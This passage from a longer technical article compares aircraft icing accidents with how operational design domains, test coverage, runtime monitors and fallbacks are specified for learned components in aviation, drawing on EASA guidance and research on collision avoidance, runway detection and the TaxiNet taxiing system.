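The chime was also ambiguous, because the ice detector, a boot fault, DEGRADED PERF and INCREASE SPEED all triggered the same sound and the same amber master light. The pilots had to read a smaller message to tell them apart. They switched off the boots four seconds after INCREASE SPEED appeared. CENIPA infers that they took it for another boot fault, in which case they responded to the final alert but misread it.

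Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident ATR 72-500 (72-212A) PP-PTU, Friday 26 July 2013* reproduces CENIPA's findings on an earlier case of the same problem, in which the crew did not recognise severe icing or realise that ice had stalled their aeroplane.

The Straits Times' *Brazil report cites icing, pilot actions, safety culture in deadly Voepass crash* quotes an investigator as saying that 19 factors contributed to the accident. The accident report lists 19 but marks four as undetermined, including the pilots' training and the design of the INCREASE SPEED alert. SNA, the Brazilian aircrew union, emphasises the airline's chronic failures in operations and maintenance. The evidence supports the union's point, although it doesn't explain why this crew climbed into forecast icing after one of them had named a safer altitude.

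Brazil's aviation regulator had evidence of these failures before the crash. Its audits had found that Voepass staff often reported defects informally or not at all, yet the airline kept flying until the regulator suspended it in March 2025. *Ten Reflections for Civil Aviation Authorities* (2026), from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, draws lessons for regulators from the accident.

### Changing the alerts

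CENIPA asked EASA to work with ATR on several changes. The first is to consider making acceleration to 30 knots above the minimum icing speed an immediate action in the DEGRADED PERF procedure. The procedure recommended that speed but only required crews to stay at least 10 knots above the minimum. The pilots of Flight 2283 had set the minimum at 165 knots. They were flying at 185 knots when the alert appeared, which met the 175-knot requirement but was 10 knots below the recommended speed.

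Another recommendation concerns the autopilot's bank angle. The navigation mode in use on Flight 2283 allowed up to 27 degrees of bank, and the iced aeroplane overshot to 32. Stall speed rises with the square root of load factor, so a level turn raises it by about 6% at 27 degrees and about 9% at 32 degrees. The autopilot's low-bank setting, with a maximum of 15 degrees, would have kept the increase below 2%. Under the existing procedure, crews were to select low bank if they could not accelerate, but this also meant leaving the navigation mode.

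CENIPA also asked EASA and ATR to consider raising INCREASE SPEED from a caution to a warning. It would then have a red light and a repeating chime, so pilots would be less likely to confuse it with a boot fault. ATR had not made this change when the report came out.

ATR has revised the monitoring software, and EASA had certified the new version by the time of the report. It monitors the whole flight, whether or not the aeroplane has detected icing, and compares the speed with the icing minimum instead of an expected cruising speed. CRUISE SPEED LOW and DEGRADED PERF now stay on for 60 seconds after their causes disappear, so they flicker less. When ATR ran the data from Flight 2283 through it, the new version produced fewer CRUISE SPEED LOW advisories and an additional DEGRADED PERF alert about 27 minutes before the one the crew received.

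This is a manufacturer's simulation of a single flight, but the changes address the right problem. Fewer routine advisories should give pilots less reason to dismiss the next one, and 27 minutes is ample time to descend 5,000 feet. The last DEGRADED PERF alert would have come only 31 seconds earlier, which would have helped little if the crew had again waited for the controller's permission to descend.

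## How operating domains are written for learned systems

Developers of a learned system have to write down its operational design domain before anyone can tell that the system has left it. For road vehicles, they can follow ISO 34503, an international standard from August 2023. It sorts operating conditions into scenery (fixed things such as the road layout), environmental conditions (weather, and also radio and satellite links) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). Developers enter each condition in a table and mark it as included or excluded. A motorway system might include speeds up to 60 km/h and exclude snow. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) adapt this format to aircraft in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. They explain that including a condition means claiming that the system works in that condition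 combined with every other included one. Developers also assume that anything missing from the table has no effect on the system, and they have to check that assumption separately.

### Two domains in one aircraft

In the car industry, an ODD usually describes a complete driving feature. EASA, the European aviation regulator, uses the term *operational domain* (OD) for the conditions in which the whole system has to work, described so that its users can understand them. The ODD applies only to the learned component inside that system, which EASA calls the "AI/ML constituent". This constituent consists of one or more trained models plus the ordinary software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs.

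A model's ODD can differ from the OD of the whole system even when both describe the same flight. Pilots think of altitude as height above sea level, but a collision-avoidance model may receive only the difference in altitude between two aircraft. Its ODD then needs limits on that difference, and its developers have to trace those limits back to the ones for the whole system. The ODD can also be wider than the OD, because developers may train a model on speeds the aircraft will never reach to make the model behave more steadily within the aircraft's actual range.

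Because of distribution shift, the component's ODD has to state how often values occur as well as their range. Werner and colleagues therefore add columns to the table for each parameter's distribution and the sensor that supplies its value. Some parameters have no sensor. Fog, for instance, changes camera images, but there may be no instrument on board that detects it. It still belongs in the ODD because the developers need to make sure their training images include it.

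EASA places this work in a *W-shaped process*. Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V, running down from requirements to detailed design and back up through tests at each level. A learned component needs two Vs side by side. In the first, developers set the requirements and the ODD, collect data that match them, train a model and verify it. In the second, they convert the model into software for the aircraft's computers and verify it again, because the conversion may have changed its behaviour. They also check the data and the training independently before confirming that the component meets its requirements.

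The ODD determines both the training data and the test data, so an omission from it can go undetected through every later step. The ATR 72's icing approval had the same weakness, since all its icing tests relied on Appendix C. EASA's guidance relies on specialists to review the parameters for gaps.

### Rules still in draft

None of this is binding yet. AVweb's September 2026 article *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and closed the comment period in March 2026, but had not yet answered the comments. The proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. EASA plans a second proposal to apply these general requirements to particular areas of aviation. The news site Unmanned Airspace expected that proposal in 2026.

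In June 2026 EASA also extended its concept paper, the guidance that the two domains and the W-shaped process come from. The new version adds "advanced automation", which EASA described to ICAO as systems that may operate with little or no real-time human intervention. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard is one text with two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still lists the standard as under development. The European working group is also preparing supporting documents, which EUROCAE schedules for June 2027. For now, developers writing an aviation ODD have to work from drafts and research papers.

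### Data inside, at the edge of and outside a domain

The paper by Kaakai and colleagues is a good guide to the thinking behind the standard, because Kaakai co-chairs the European group writing it. They sort a domain's parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters, such as air temperature or the brightness of a camera image, describe conditions outside the aircraft. Operational parameters, such as altitude, Mach number and angle of attack, describe the aircraft's own state. System health parameters specify which failures the component must tolerate, such as a lost sensor or a damaged control surface. It is easy to forget that equipment failures can put an aircraft outside its approved conditions. Voepass Flight 2283 was outside its icing approval partly because its de-icing boots were failing.

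They then classify the data that a learned component may receive, using the take-off component from the first section as an example. Its model covers speeds from a standstill to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from sea level to 15,000 feet, while the component that contains the model also covers altitudes down to 1,300 feet below sea level.

| Category | Meaning | Example for the take-off model |
|---|---|---|
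| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | Two or more parameters at their limits, in a combination the system must handle | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Infeasible corner case | Two or more parameters at their limits, in a combination outside the domain | Standstill at 15,000 feet, where no runway exists |
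| Outlier | Data outside the domain | Mach 0.4 at 1,300 feet below sea level |
| Inlier | Faulty data that look normal | Mach 0.35 at 2,000 feet, when the true altitude is 20,000 |
| Novelty | Data within every stated limit that a better description would have excluded | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet, in warmer air than in the training data |

The paper's formal definition of a corner case requires only one parameter to be at its limit, which would make every edge case a corner case too. The table instead follows the paper's examples, in which two parameters are at their limits.

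A data point's category depends on whether it is judged against the model's domain or the component's. Mach 0.1 at sea level is an edge case for the model but nominal for the component, whose altitude range extends below sea level. Mach 0.4 at 1,300 feet below sea level is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the component. The component must therefore accept this input without passing it to the model, for example by sending it to a conventional program.

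The model has to behave correctly on nominal data, edge cases and feasible corner cases. A rectangular domain with two parameters has four corners, so this is manageable. A domain with twenty parameters could have 2²⁰ corners, over a million.

Inliers and novelty data are harder to handle than outliers because they pass a check on the stated limits. A second, independent sensor may expose an inlier. If one altimeter reads 2,000 feet and another reads 20,000, at least one is wrong. Comparing sensors may not reveal novelty data, because both readings can be correct. Kaakai and colleagues point out that if a monitor could detect such data directly, the feature it used would already be among the domain's parameters. A monitor can sometimes catch an implausible output, but the main remedy is to search more thoroughly for parameters during development.

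The paper's novelty example leaves out air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aeroplane at the same true speed has a lower Mach number on a hot day, and the model may respond as if the aeroplane were flying more slowly. The paper's figures exaggerate this effect. If only the temperature changed, the air at 14,000 feet would have to be about 190 °C to lower Mach 0.3 to 0.225. A day 20 °C warmer than standard would lower it only to about 0.29.

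The category itself matters more than this example suggests. Appendix C describes icing clouds with only a few variables. If drop size had not been one of them, some freezing drizzle would have counted as ordinary cloud.

### A domain for a collision-avoidance system

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have tried to follow EASA's guidance from start to finish on a realistic example based on ACAS X, a new-generation collision-avoidance system. ACAS X looks up its advice to pilots in large precomputed tables. These are hard to fit into certified aircraft computers, so researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce them in less memory. The networks make some errors, which developers can correct by adding a small table of exceptions. DLR's research version, pyCASX, has one network for vertical advice and another for horizontal.

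Werner and colleagues started from a description of how pilots would use the system. From this they wrote its OD in the tabular format, with entries including:

| Category | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Class C airspace from 10,000 to 66,000 feet | Terrain and structures |
| Environment | Satellite positioning; radio position reports with a range of at least 20 nautical miles | Any adverse weather |
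| Dynamic elements | Other aeroplanes, at up to 0.06 per square nautical mile; airspeeds of 0 to 600 knots; climbs and descents of up to 5,000 feet per minute | |

The density limit allows about 75 aircraft within 20 nautical miles. The aeroplane carrying the system must also be able to climb or descend at no less than 2,000 feet per minute so that its pilots can follow the advice.

The next step was to decide which functions needed a learned component. Conventional software and hardware could detect other aircraft, choose between conflicting advice and alert the pilots. Neural networks were used only to calculate the advice, and each network needed its own ODD because it was trained on different data.

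The operating domain for the vertical network omits latitude and longitude, since the network can resolve a conflict anywhere, and terrain, since a separate system warns pilots about it. It replaces altitude with the difference in altitude between the two aircraft. It keeps the flight rules and the type of route, although neither is an input to the network, because both affect how pilots fly and therefore which encounters are common in the data.

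The OD also shows two weaknesses of writing a domain as a table. The table allows any combination of values within its included ranges, so it includes an aeroplane at 66,000 feet with an airspeed of zero. A flight envelope excludes this state because its speed limits depend on altitude, weight and load. A table can exclude it only if the developers add rules that link the rows. The other weakness is the phrase "any adverse weather", which specifies nothing that a pilot or monitor could measure.

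Werner and colleagues say that their framework produced a more detailed ODD than others for the same use. The added detail should help developers choose data, but it does not make the limits correct. They also acknowledge that the framework meets only some of EASA's objectives and would not be enough for a complete safety argument.

### Inferring a domain from recorded data

Experts may not know how all the parameters interact, particularly when weather is involved. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose inferring the domain from records of past operation. Each recorded condition becomes an *anchor point* with a bell-shaped function, or *kernel*, around it. The kernel's value is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. A new condition x therefore gets a value from every anchor, and the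 method combines them:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x))

A condition x is inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold, which was 0.9923 for the vertical network. If two anchors each contribute 0.6 and the rest contribute nothing, α(x) is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. Five such anchors give 0.990 and six give 0.996, so six are needed to reach the threshold. A condition is therefore inside if it is very close to one recorded condition or fairly close to several.

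Anchors with near neighbours get wide kernels, which fill the gaps between them, while isolated anchors get narrow ones so that a stray record doesn't bring a large region into the domain. Developers choose what share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake, and the method uses held-out records to set the threshold. Developers can also supply conditions they know are outside the domain. The method then shrinks the nearby kernels until each of those conditions scores below a set maximum.

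DLR tried this on both pyCASX networks, whose true domain was known. They generated a million test conditions. Half were spread evenly over the permitted ranges and slightly beyond them, and half were close to recorded conditions. The developers allowed 10% false exclusions.

| | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor points | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Test conditions truly inside the domain | 78.9% | 73.8% |
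| Accepted conditions that were truly inside | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Truly inside conditions that the method accepted | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The inferred domain almost never admitted a condition that it should have excluded, but it left out 41% of the valid test conditions for the vertical network and 54% for the horizontal one. These figures can exceed the 10% budget because the budget applies to conditions that occur as often as they did in the records. The test conditions were spread more widely, and the records had never reached large parts of the known domain. The inferred domain is useful for showing where developers have evidence, but it is too narrow to define where the system should work.

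A simpler method is to draw the *convex hull*, the tightest boundary without dents or holes that encloses all the points. In another experiment, Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the vertical domain and checked how often each method wrongly accepted points from it. The hull accepted 54.7% of them and the kernel method 4.2%. When the developers supplied records from that region as examples to exclude, the kernel method accepted 0.55%.

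This last improvement depended on someone knowing that the region should be excluded. The method finds where data are plentiful, so dangerous conditions in the records will remain inside the domain unless developers label them. If airlines had used it on their ATR flights before 1994, every uneventful hold in freezing drizzle would have been a reason to include those conditions. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also have not tested how well the method works with wrongly labelled records or when the data in service differ from the development data.

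### Counting what the tests have reached

Developers have to show that their tests cover the domain, however they defined it. One approach is to divide each parameter's range into bins and count the combinations, or cells. Three parameters with ten bins each make 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 cells, a modest number to simulate. Twenty parameters make 10²⁰ cells, and simulating each one once would take about 3 million years at a million simulations per second. Halving the width of the bins multiplies the number of cells by 8 for three parameters and by more than a million for twenty.

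In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to reduce the count. They used a vertical collision-avoidance system with five variables.

| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in altitude | ±1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own rate of climb or descent | ±3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
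| Other aircraft's rate | ±3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine possibilities | 9 | 1 |
| **Cells** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

They then removed cells that could not lead to a collision or were not critical. The first rule used the aircraft's maximum rate of climb or descent. With t seconds left, a near collision is possible only if the difference in altitude is no more than

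100 + (3,200 ÷ 60) × t feet.

At 10 seconds the limit was 633 feet, so the first rule removed cells with a larger difference. From about 26 seconds, it had to keep the whole 1,500-foot range. The second rule removed encounters in which the two aircraft were already moving apart vertically. Together, the rules left 76,416 cells, a reduction of 60%.

DLR compared these cells with 1.97 million rows of data from its earlier simulations. The data covered 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%), but the rules had discarded more than two-thirds of those. Of the 76,416 cells that remained, the data covered only 2,001 (2.62%). These low figures show that the number of records is a poor guide to coverage, but they can't be used to judge the system, because the simulations weren't designed to cover the domain. The method also lists the 74,415 missing cells, which developers can turn into new simulations.

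Most of the reduction came from the simplification made before the two rules were applied. In these simulations the other aircraft always flew level, so its rate of climb needed only one bin. Testing all 76,416 cells would therefore still leave out encounters in which the other aircraft climbs or descends. Restoring the 32 bins for its rate of climb would bring the count before the rules back to 6,144,000. The second rule is also less reliable than the first, because an aircraft moving away from another can turn back towards it.

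Rules of this kind do not shrink a large domain enough, since removing 60% of 10²⁰ cells still leaves 4 × 10¹⁹. The paper suggests combining related parameters, such as the type and intensity of rain, but the collision-avoidance example was too small to need this.

A cell counts as covered after a single simulation, even if the system gave the wrong advice. Stefani and colleagues therefore treat coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

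Their count gives every cell equal weight, however often pilots meet that encounter. The same group's follow-up, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), deals with *representativeness*, which is how closely the data match the frequencies in the ODD. EASA's guidance mentions the chi-squared test for this, but with large data sets the test detects differences too small to matter. Suppose half of all encounters in the ODD involve a climb, compared with 50.1% in the data. With 2,000 records the chi-squared statistic is 0.008, far below the usual cut-off of 3.84, but with 2 million records it is 8 and the data fail the test.

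They propose measuring the size of the mismatch instead, for instance with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For each bin, one multiplies the expected share P by the logarithm of P/Q, where Q is the share in the data, and then adds the results. If the ODD expects an even split between climbs and descents but the data contain 80% climbs, the divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.22.

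This figure does not increase with the number of records. On the paper's scale, which is not a regulatory limit, values below 0.05 are excellent, values of 0.5 or more are a failure, and 0.22 means more data are needed where they are sparse. But the check examines one parameter at a time, so the data could contain the right shares of climbs and short warning times without including any climb with a short warning time.

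### What pairwise coverage leaves untested

To catch gaps like that one, EASA's guidance anticipates *pairwise* coverage, in which every value of each parameter appears at least once with every value of every other. Twenty parameters form 190 pairs, and with ten bins per parameter, each pair has 100 combinations, for 19,000 in all. Each test sets all twenty parameters and so covers one combination from every pair, which means at least 100 tests are needed. Even if a real set needs several times as many, developers can run it in an afternoon of simulation.

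Pairwise testing needs fewer tests because it does not require covering combinations of three or more values. Twenty parameters form 1,140 groups of three, with 1,000 combinations each, or 1,140,000 in total. A set of 200 tests can cover at most 228,000 of these, or 20%, and only 200 of the 10²⁰ combinations of all twenty parameters. If a failure needs three particular values at once, pairwise tests may find it by luck, but the method does not guarantee it.

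The Roselawn accident involved a combination of this kind. Consider just three choices with two values each: ordinary or large drops, flaps retracted or extended while the ice forms, and flaps retracted or extended afterwards. There are eight possible tests, and these four cover every pair:

| Drops | Flaps while the ice forms | Flaps afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Retracted | Retracted |
| Large | Extended | Extended |
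| Ordinary | Retracted | Extended |
| Ordinary | Extended | Retracted |

The set includes large drops with the flaps extended during icing, large drops with the flaps retracted afterwards, and a change from extended to retracted, but never all three together, as happened on Flight 4184. Engineers can add a particular combination by hand, but only if they suspect it matters, and ATR said it did not suspect this one.

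## Automatic monitors and fallbacks for learned systems

Developers can't test every combination of conditions before release, so they also need to detect when a learned system in operation has left the conditions they vouch for. A *runtime monitor* is a separate check that does this. It helps only if a person or a simpler machine can take over safely when the monitor trips.

### Checking conditions against the written domain

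A domain monitor compares measurements with the limits in the operational design domain. For each condition, developers choose a sensor and set an alarm slightly inside the limit to allow for sensor error. If the domain ends at 60 km/h and the speed reading can be wrong by 2 km/h, the alarm should trip at 58 km/h. The alarms follow written rules, so engineers can verify them much as they verify other software.

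Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built such a monitor for a neural network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. Their domain requires distinctive runway markings, a fully visible runway, clear daylight without bad weather, and an aircraft inside an approach cone. The cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles along the approach and 4 degrees to either side, with limits on the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. Satellite and inertial sensors could supply the position and angles, but the image set had no weather records, so the monitor checked only position and angles and would pass an aircraft in fog if those were within limits.

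A domain monitor cannot detect conditions that no sensor measures or that the developers left out of the domain. It also misses failures that happen while every condition in the domain is met. Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, describe a DLR tool that generates both test scenarios and a monitor from one machine-readable domain, using simulated rain, snow, fog and daylight. This keeps the tests and the monitor consistent, but both share any gap in the domain.

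### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

An out-of-distribution detector compares each input with the development data instead of with written limits. It reduces the input to a list of numbers, such as an image's brightness and amount of edge detail, and scores how unusual they are. Developers choose a threshold for that score using ordinary records held back from training. If they accept a 5% false-alarm rate, they set the threshold so that 5% of those records score above it.

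A distance score measures how far the input is from the nearest recorded examples. A density score measures how many examples are close to the input, so an input next to a single stray example still counts as unusual. A confidence score comes from the model's own output, and the monitor trips when the score is too low, such as a 55% probability that the model has found a runway.

Confidence scores are easy to compute, but neural networks often assign high scores to wrong outputs. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) presents a network that also estimates its own error, and reports that these estimates are well calibrated. If a calibrated network gives 90% ranges for the positions of runway corners, about 90% of the corners should lie within them. But calibration measured on one set of images may not hold for very different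 ones.

All these scores depend on which features the developers measure. Two images can have the same brightness and edge detail even if one lacks a vital marking. Dario and colleagues also point out that a model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one, so unfamiliarity is only a rough proxy for error.

Scoring inputs one at a time can also miss distribution shift, such as when an airline moves a take-off system from passenger aircraft to freighters. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) says detectors need to find both unusual inputs and shifts in the accumulated data. Detecting a shift may take hundreds of take-offs, so it can't protect the first few.

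Developers who use a neural network as the detector also need evidence that the detector works. Christensen and colleagues left such detectors out of their comparisons because each would need its own operational design domain. Their kernel score can also serve as a monitor, and because it falls gradually, engineers could set a warning level that the score reaches before the system crosses the boundary.

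### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1% of inputs lie outside the domain, and that a monitor catches 95% of them but also trips on 5% of the inputs inside. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are outside and 9,900 are inside. The monitor raises 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so the chance that an alarm is true is

95 / (95 + 495) = 0.16.

Most alarms are false because there are 99 times as many inputs inside the domain as outside it. The table shows how the result changes if the monitor still catches 95% of the inputs outside the domain.

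| Inputs outside the domain | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 68% |
| 1% | 5% | 16% |
| 1% | 1% | 49% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% |

At the 16% rate, a person who investigates these alarms will find nothing wrong about five times out of six. They may start to respond slowly or not at all, as Voepass crews did with their speed advisories. A camera system that checks ten images a second would also raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

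Developers can lower the false-alarm rate by requiring three alarms in a row. If the images were independent, the rate would fall from 5% to 0.0125%, and the monitor would still catch 86% of departures on the first three images. But successive images are nearly identical, so glare that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next. Waiting also uses up time that the fallback may need.

An automatic fallback won't lose patience, but it will intervene needlessly 495 times for every 95 times it is needed. Let *h* be the chance of an accident if the system continues outside its domain, and *r* the chance of one each time the fallback takes over. If the risk inside the domain is negligible, the expected number of accidents is 100*h* without the monitor and 590*r* + 5*h* with it. The monitor reduces the total only if

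590*r* < 95*h*, or *r* < 0.16*h*.

The fallback must therefore be less than about a sixth as dangerous as continuing outside the domain. Slowing an aircraft on an empty taxiway may easily meet this condition, but stopping it on a runway where another aircraft is about to land may not.

### Measurements on runway images

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the network's training data. One was the check on the approach cone. An input monitor flagged images whose brightness, saturation, edge detail or entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) was extreme compared with the training images. An internal monitor recorded the values in the network's last layer before the output each time the network correctly detected a training runway, and drew boxes around groups of these values. It tripped when the values for a new detection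 fell outside every box.

Without a monitor, the network made an error on 20.2% of the images. This was by a strict standard, which counted a prediction as an error if the predicted and true outlines of the runway shared less than 70% of their combined area. In the table, the middle three columns are percentages of all images, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Rejections that were errors |
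|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach cone | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together the three monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of the images. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught errors on 8.2% of all images, compared with 9.7% for the monitors. Among the images that passed all three monitors, the error rate was still about 18%.

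Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors are complementary because their combined gain was nearly the sum of their separate gains. This is weak evidence, since monitors that rejected images at random would also catch more errors together than separately. Only the internal monitor was clearly better than chance at finding errors on these images.

The cone check was designed to enforce the domain, not to predict errors, so it may be working as intended even when it rejects a correct result. But this network performed only slightly worse outside the cone, where it erred on 22% of images, than inside, where it erred on 20%.

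The input monitor did better when the researchers degraded the images. In the brightest set, the network's error rate rose to 61%, and the monitor caught every error by rejecting every image. With mild random noise, it again caught every error, but it rejected 99.8% of the images, most of which the network had handled correctly. With a moderate "frosted" blur, it caught only about one error in six, because most of these images still had ordinary values for all four properties.

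The internal monitor did poorly on noisy images. At the highest noise level, the network was wrong on 82% of the images, and the monitor caught fewer than 6% of those errors. One possible reason is that the monitor examines only what the network detects, so it may have nothing to check when the network does not detect the runway.

The input monitor was deliberately simple, and better detectors may exist. The error rates are for single images, but a landing system could compare many images during an approach. Even so, Dario and colleagues say monitors that reject this many usable images are not ready for safety-critical systems.

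### What EASA asks developers to monitor

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026), EASA's draft guidance goes beyond the written domain and identifies three targets for monitoring in operation: the model's input, its output and its internal "situation representation". A domain monitor is one of the input checks. Werner and colleagues add that developers should use the component's ODD to define how it behaves on out-of-distribution data, and should describe scenarios in which the system is outside its designed conditions to clarify its fallback measures and limitations. EASA's guidance sets objectives but leaves the choice of tools and methods to developers.

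Valentin and colleagues tried to monitor the internal representation of a network that locates the four corners of a runway. They interpreted the network's internal features as a stand-in for what EASA calls the situation representation, and broke them down into 512 recurring patterns. They classed a pattern as content, such as a runway edge, if it appeared at similar rates in images from four sources, and otherwise as style, such as the colours typical of one satellite map. About 82% of the network's output depended on content patterns.

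Their monitor looks for 34 of the patterns and flags an image if too few are present. It achieved an AUROC of 0.96, meaning it would correctly rank a random pair of images, one from each of two groups, 96% of the time. Every image in one group contained the runway, while every image in the other had all four runway corners outside the picture. The result is good evidence that the monitor can detect when there is no runway to measure, but not that it can detect fog, glare or an unfamiliar airport. An AUROC also doesn't set a threshold or account for how rare departures are, so an operator can't use it to predict how many alarms will be true.

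### Switching while recovery is still possible

In *runtime assurance*, a learned component normally controls the machine, and a simple, verified controller takes over when a monitor trips. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a version based on ASTM F3269-17, a standard for uncrewed aircraft. Engineers need to prove that the monitor, the switch and the backup together keep the learned component's mistakes from causing harm, but not that the component never makes mistakes.

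This makes the job easier only if those parts are simpler to verify than the network, and Cofer himself asks whether that is always possible. If a conventional program could do the whole task as well, there would be little reason to use a network. A backup can often be simpler because it has less to do. For example, stopping an aircraft safely requires much less precision than steering it along a line.

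The system must also detect the problem and switch to the backup controller before recovery becomes impossible. The detect-and-exit option for icing depends on a similar time margin.

Consider an aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second and pointing 5 degrees away from the centreline. Suppose that detection and switching take one second, and that the brakes then slow it by 2 metres per second every second. It travels 10 metres before braking and 25 metres while braking. If it keeps the same heading, it drifts sideways by

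(10 + 25) × sin 5° = 3.1 metres.

If the aircraft is within 3 metres of the runway's edge when the problem begins, even a perfect backup will be too late. At 5 metres per second, that distance shrinks to 1 metre, so slowing down early leaves much more room to recover. Setting the monitor to trip earlier also leaves more room, but usually causes more false alarms.

### The TaxiNet experiments

Boeing developed TaxiNet, an experimental system, for a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. A neural network used images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft was from the runway centreline and which way it was pointing. A conventional controller used these estimates to steer. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

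Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested the taxiing system in a flight simulator. They varied the weather and time of day, and started the aircraft up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off its direction. To pass, the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. In more than 4,000 random runs, it passed 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time.

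Many of the starting positions were harsher than in ordinary taxiing, so these figures are not failure rates for normal use. But when the researchers repeated failed runs with the aircraft's true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, the controller passed every time, so the fault was in the network.

Boeing had not told the researchers which images it had used to train the network, so they had to infer its weaknesses from the results. The network did badly in dim early-morning light and at a runway intersection, where the markings disappeared. It also behaved erratically on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow moved across the picture. The erratic behaviour stopped when the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator.

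A domain monitor that checked for clear daylight would have accepted those afternoons. A brightness limit wouldn't have helped, because the network worked very well at noon, when the light was brightest. The network's developers would have needed to account for the shadow, or the combination of clear sky and time of day, when defining the domain.

The researchers retrained the network on the same number of images, drawn from a wider range of conditions. The best retrained version passed 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%. Its performance no longer depended on the time of day, but it still did badly at the intersection, so they prepared another training set with extra images from that stretch. Even after retraining, the aircraft needed protection from the remaining failures.

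Cofer, at Collins Aerospace, described a runtime assurance system for the same taxiing task. It estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network:

- The preferred monitor calculated sideways movement from GPS velocity.
- A conventional vision program looked for the centreline in the image. It took over if GPS was unavailable or less accurate, and could correct the GPS position.
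- An inertial monitor calculated movement from acceleration when both of the others were unavailable.

The fallbacks also had weaknesses. Like the network, the vision program needed visible markings, so it might fail at the same intersection. Inertial errors grow quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of half a metre after 10 seconds and 4.5 metres after 30.

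The system chose the estimate with the highest confidence and issued one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. It could base the command on the aircraft's current position or on its predicted stopping position. Slowing shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate, which could avoid an unnecessary halt on the runway. A separate detector checked whether the images resembled the training data. Cofer used it to help decide when the aircraft could resume after slowing or halting, so the main protection did not depend on recognising every unfamiliar image.

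To demonstrate the system, the team ran a network trained only on morning images at 4 p.m., and the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. It also intervened when a network trained on afternoon images ran at noon. Cofer does not report how often the monitor missed failures or caused unnecessary halts, so the demonstrations show that the design can work but not how reliably.

Monitoring position can catch an error whatever its cause, but only when the aircraft is straying or about to stray. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, describe how to build an earlier warning for TaxiNet. They simulate many runs and train a monitor to predict trouble from conditions such as the weather and time of day. They suggest leaving out the camera images and the network's output, because a monitor should use information that is reliable when the network isn't.

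Each training example covers a short period and is labeled by whether the aircraft strays soon afterwards. Developers set how far ahead the monitor predicts based on how much time the backup plan needs. A short patch of skid marks may cause an error that the aircraft recovers from, while a long patch may require a switch to manual control. Predicting further ahead gives the backup more time, but the prediction is likely to be less certain. The monitor learns only from failures that the simulator can reproduce.

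*Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* estimates how likely such a safety monitor is to trip during the operation of a similar taxiing system. Developers need this estimate before deployment because every halt, necessary or not, leaves an aircraft standing on the runway.

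## Where the comparison with aircraft holds and where it fails

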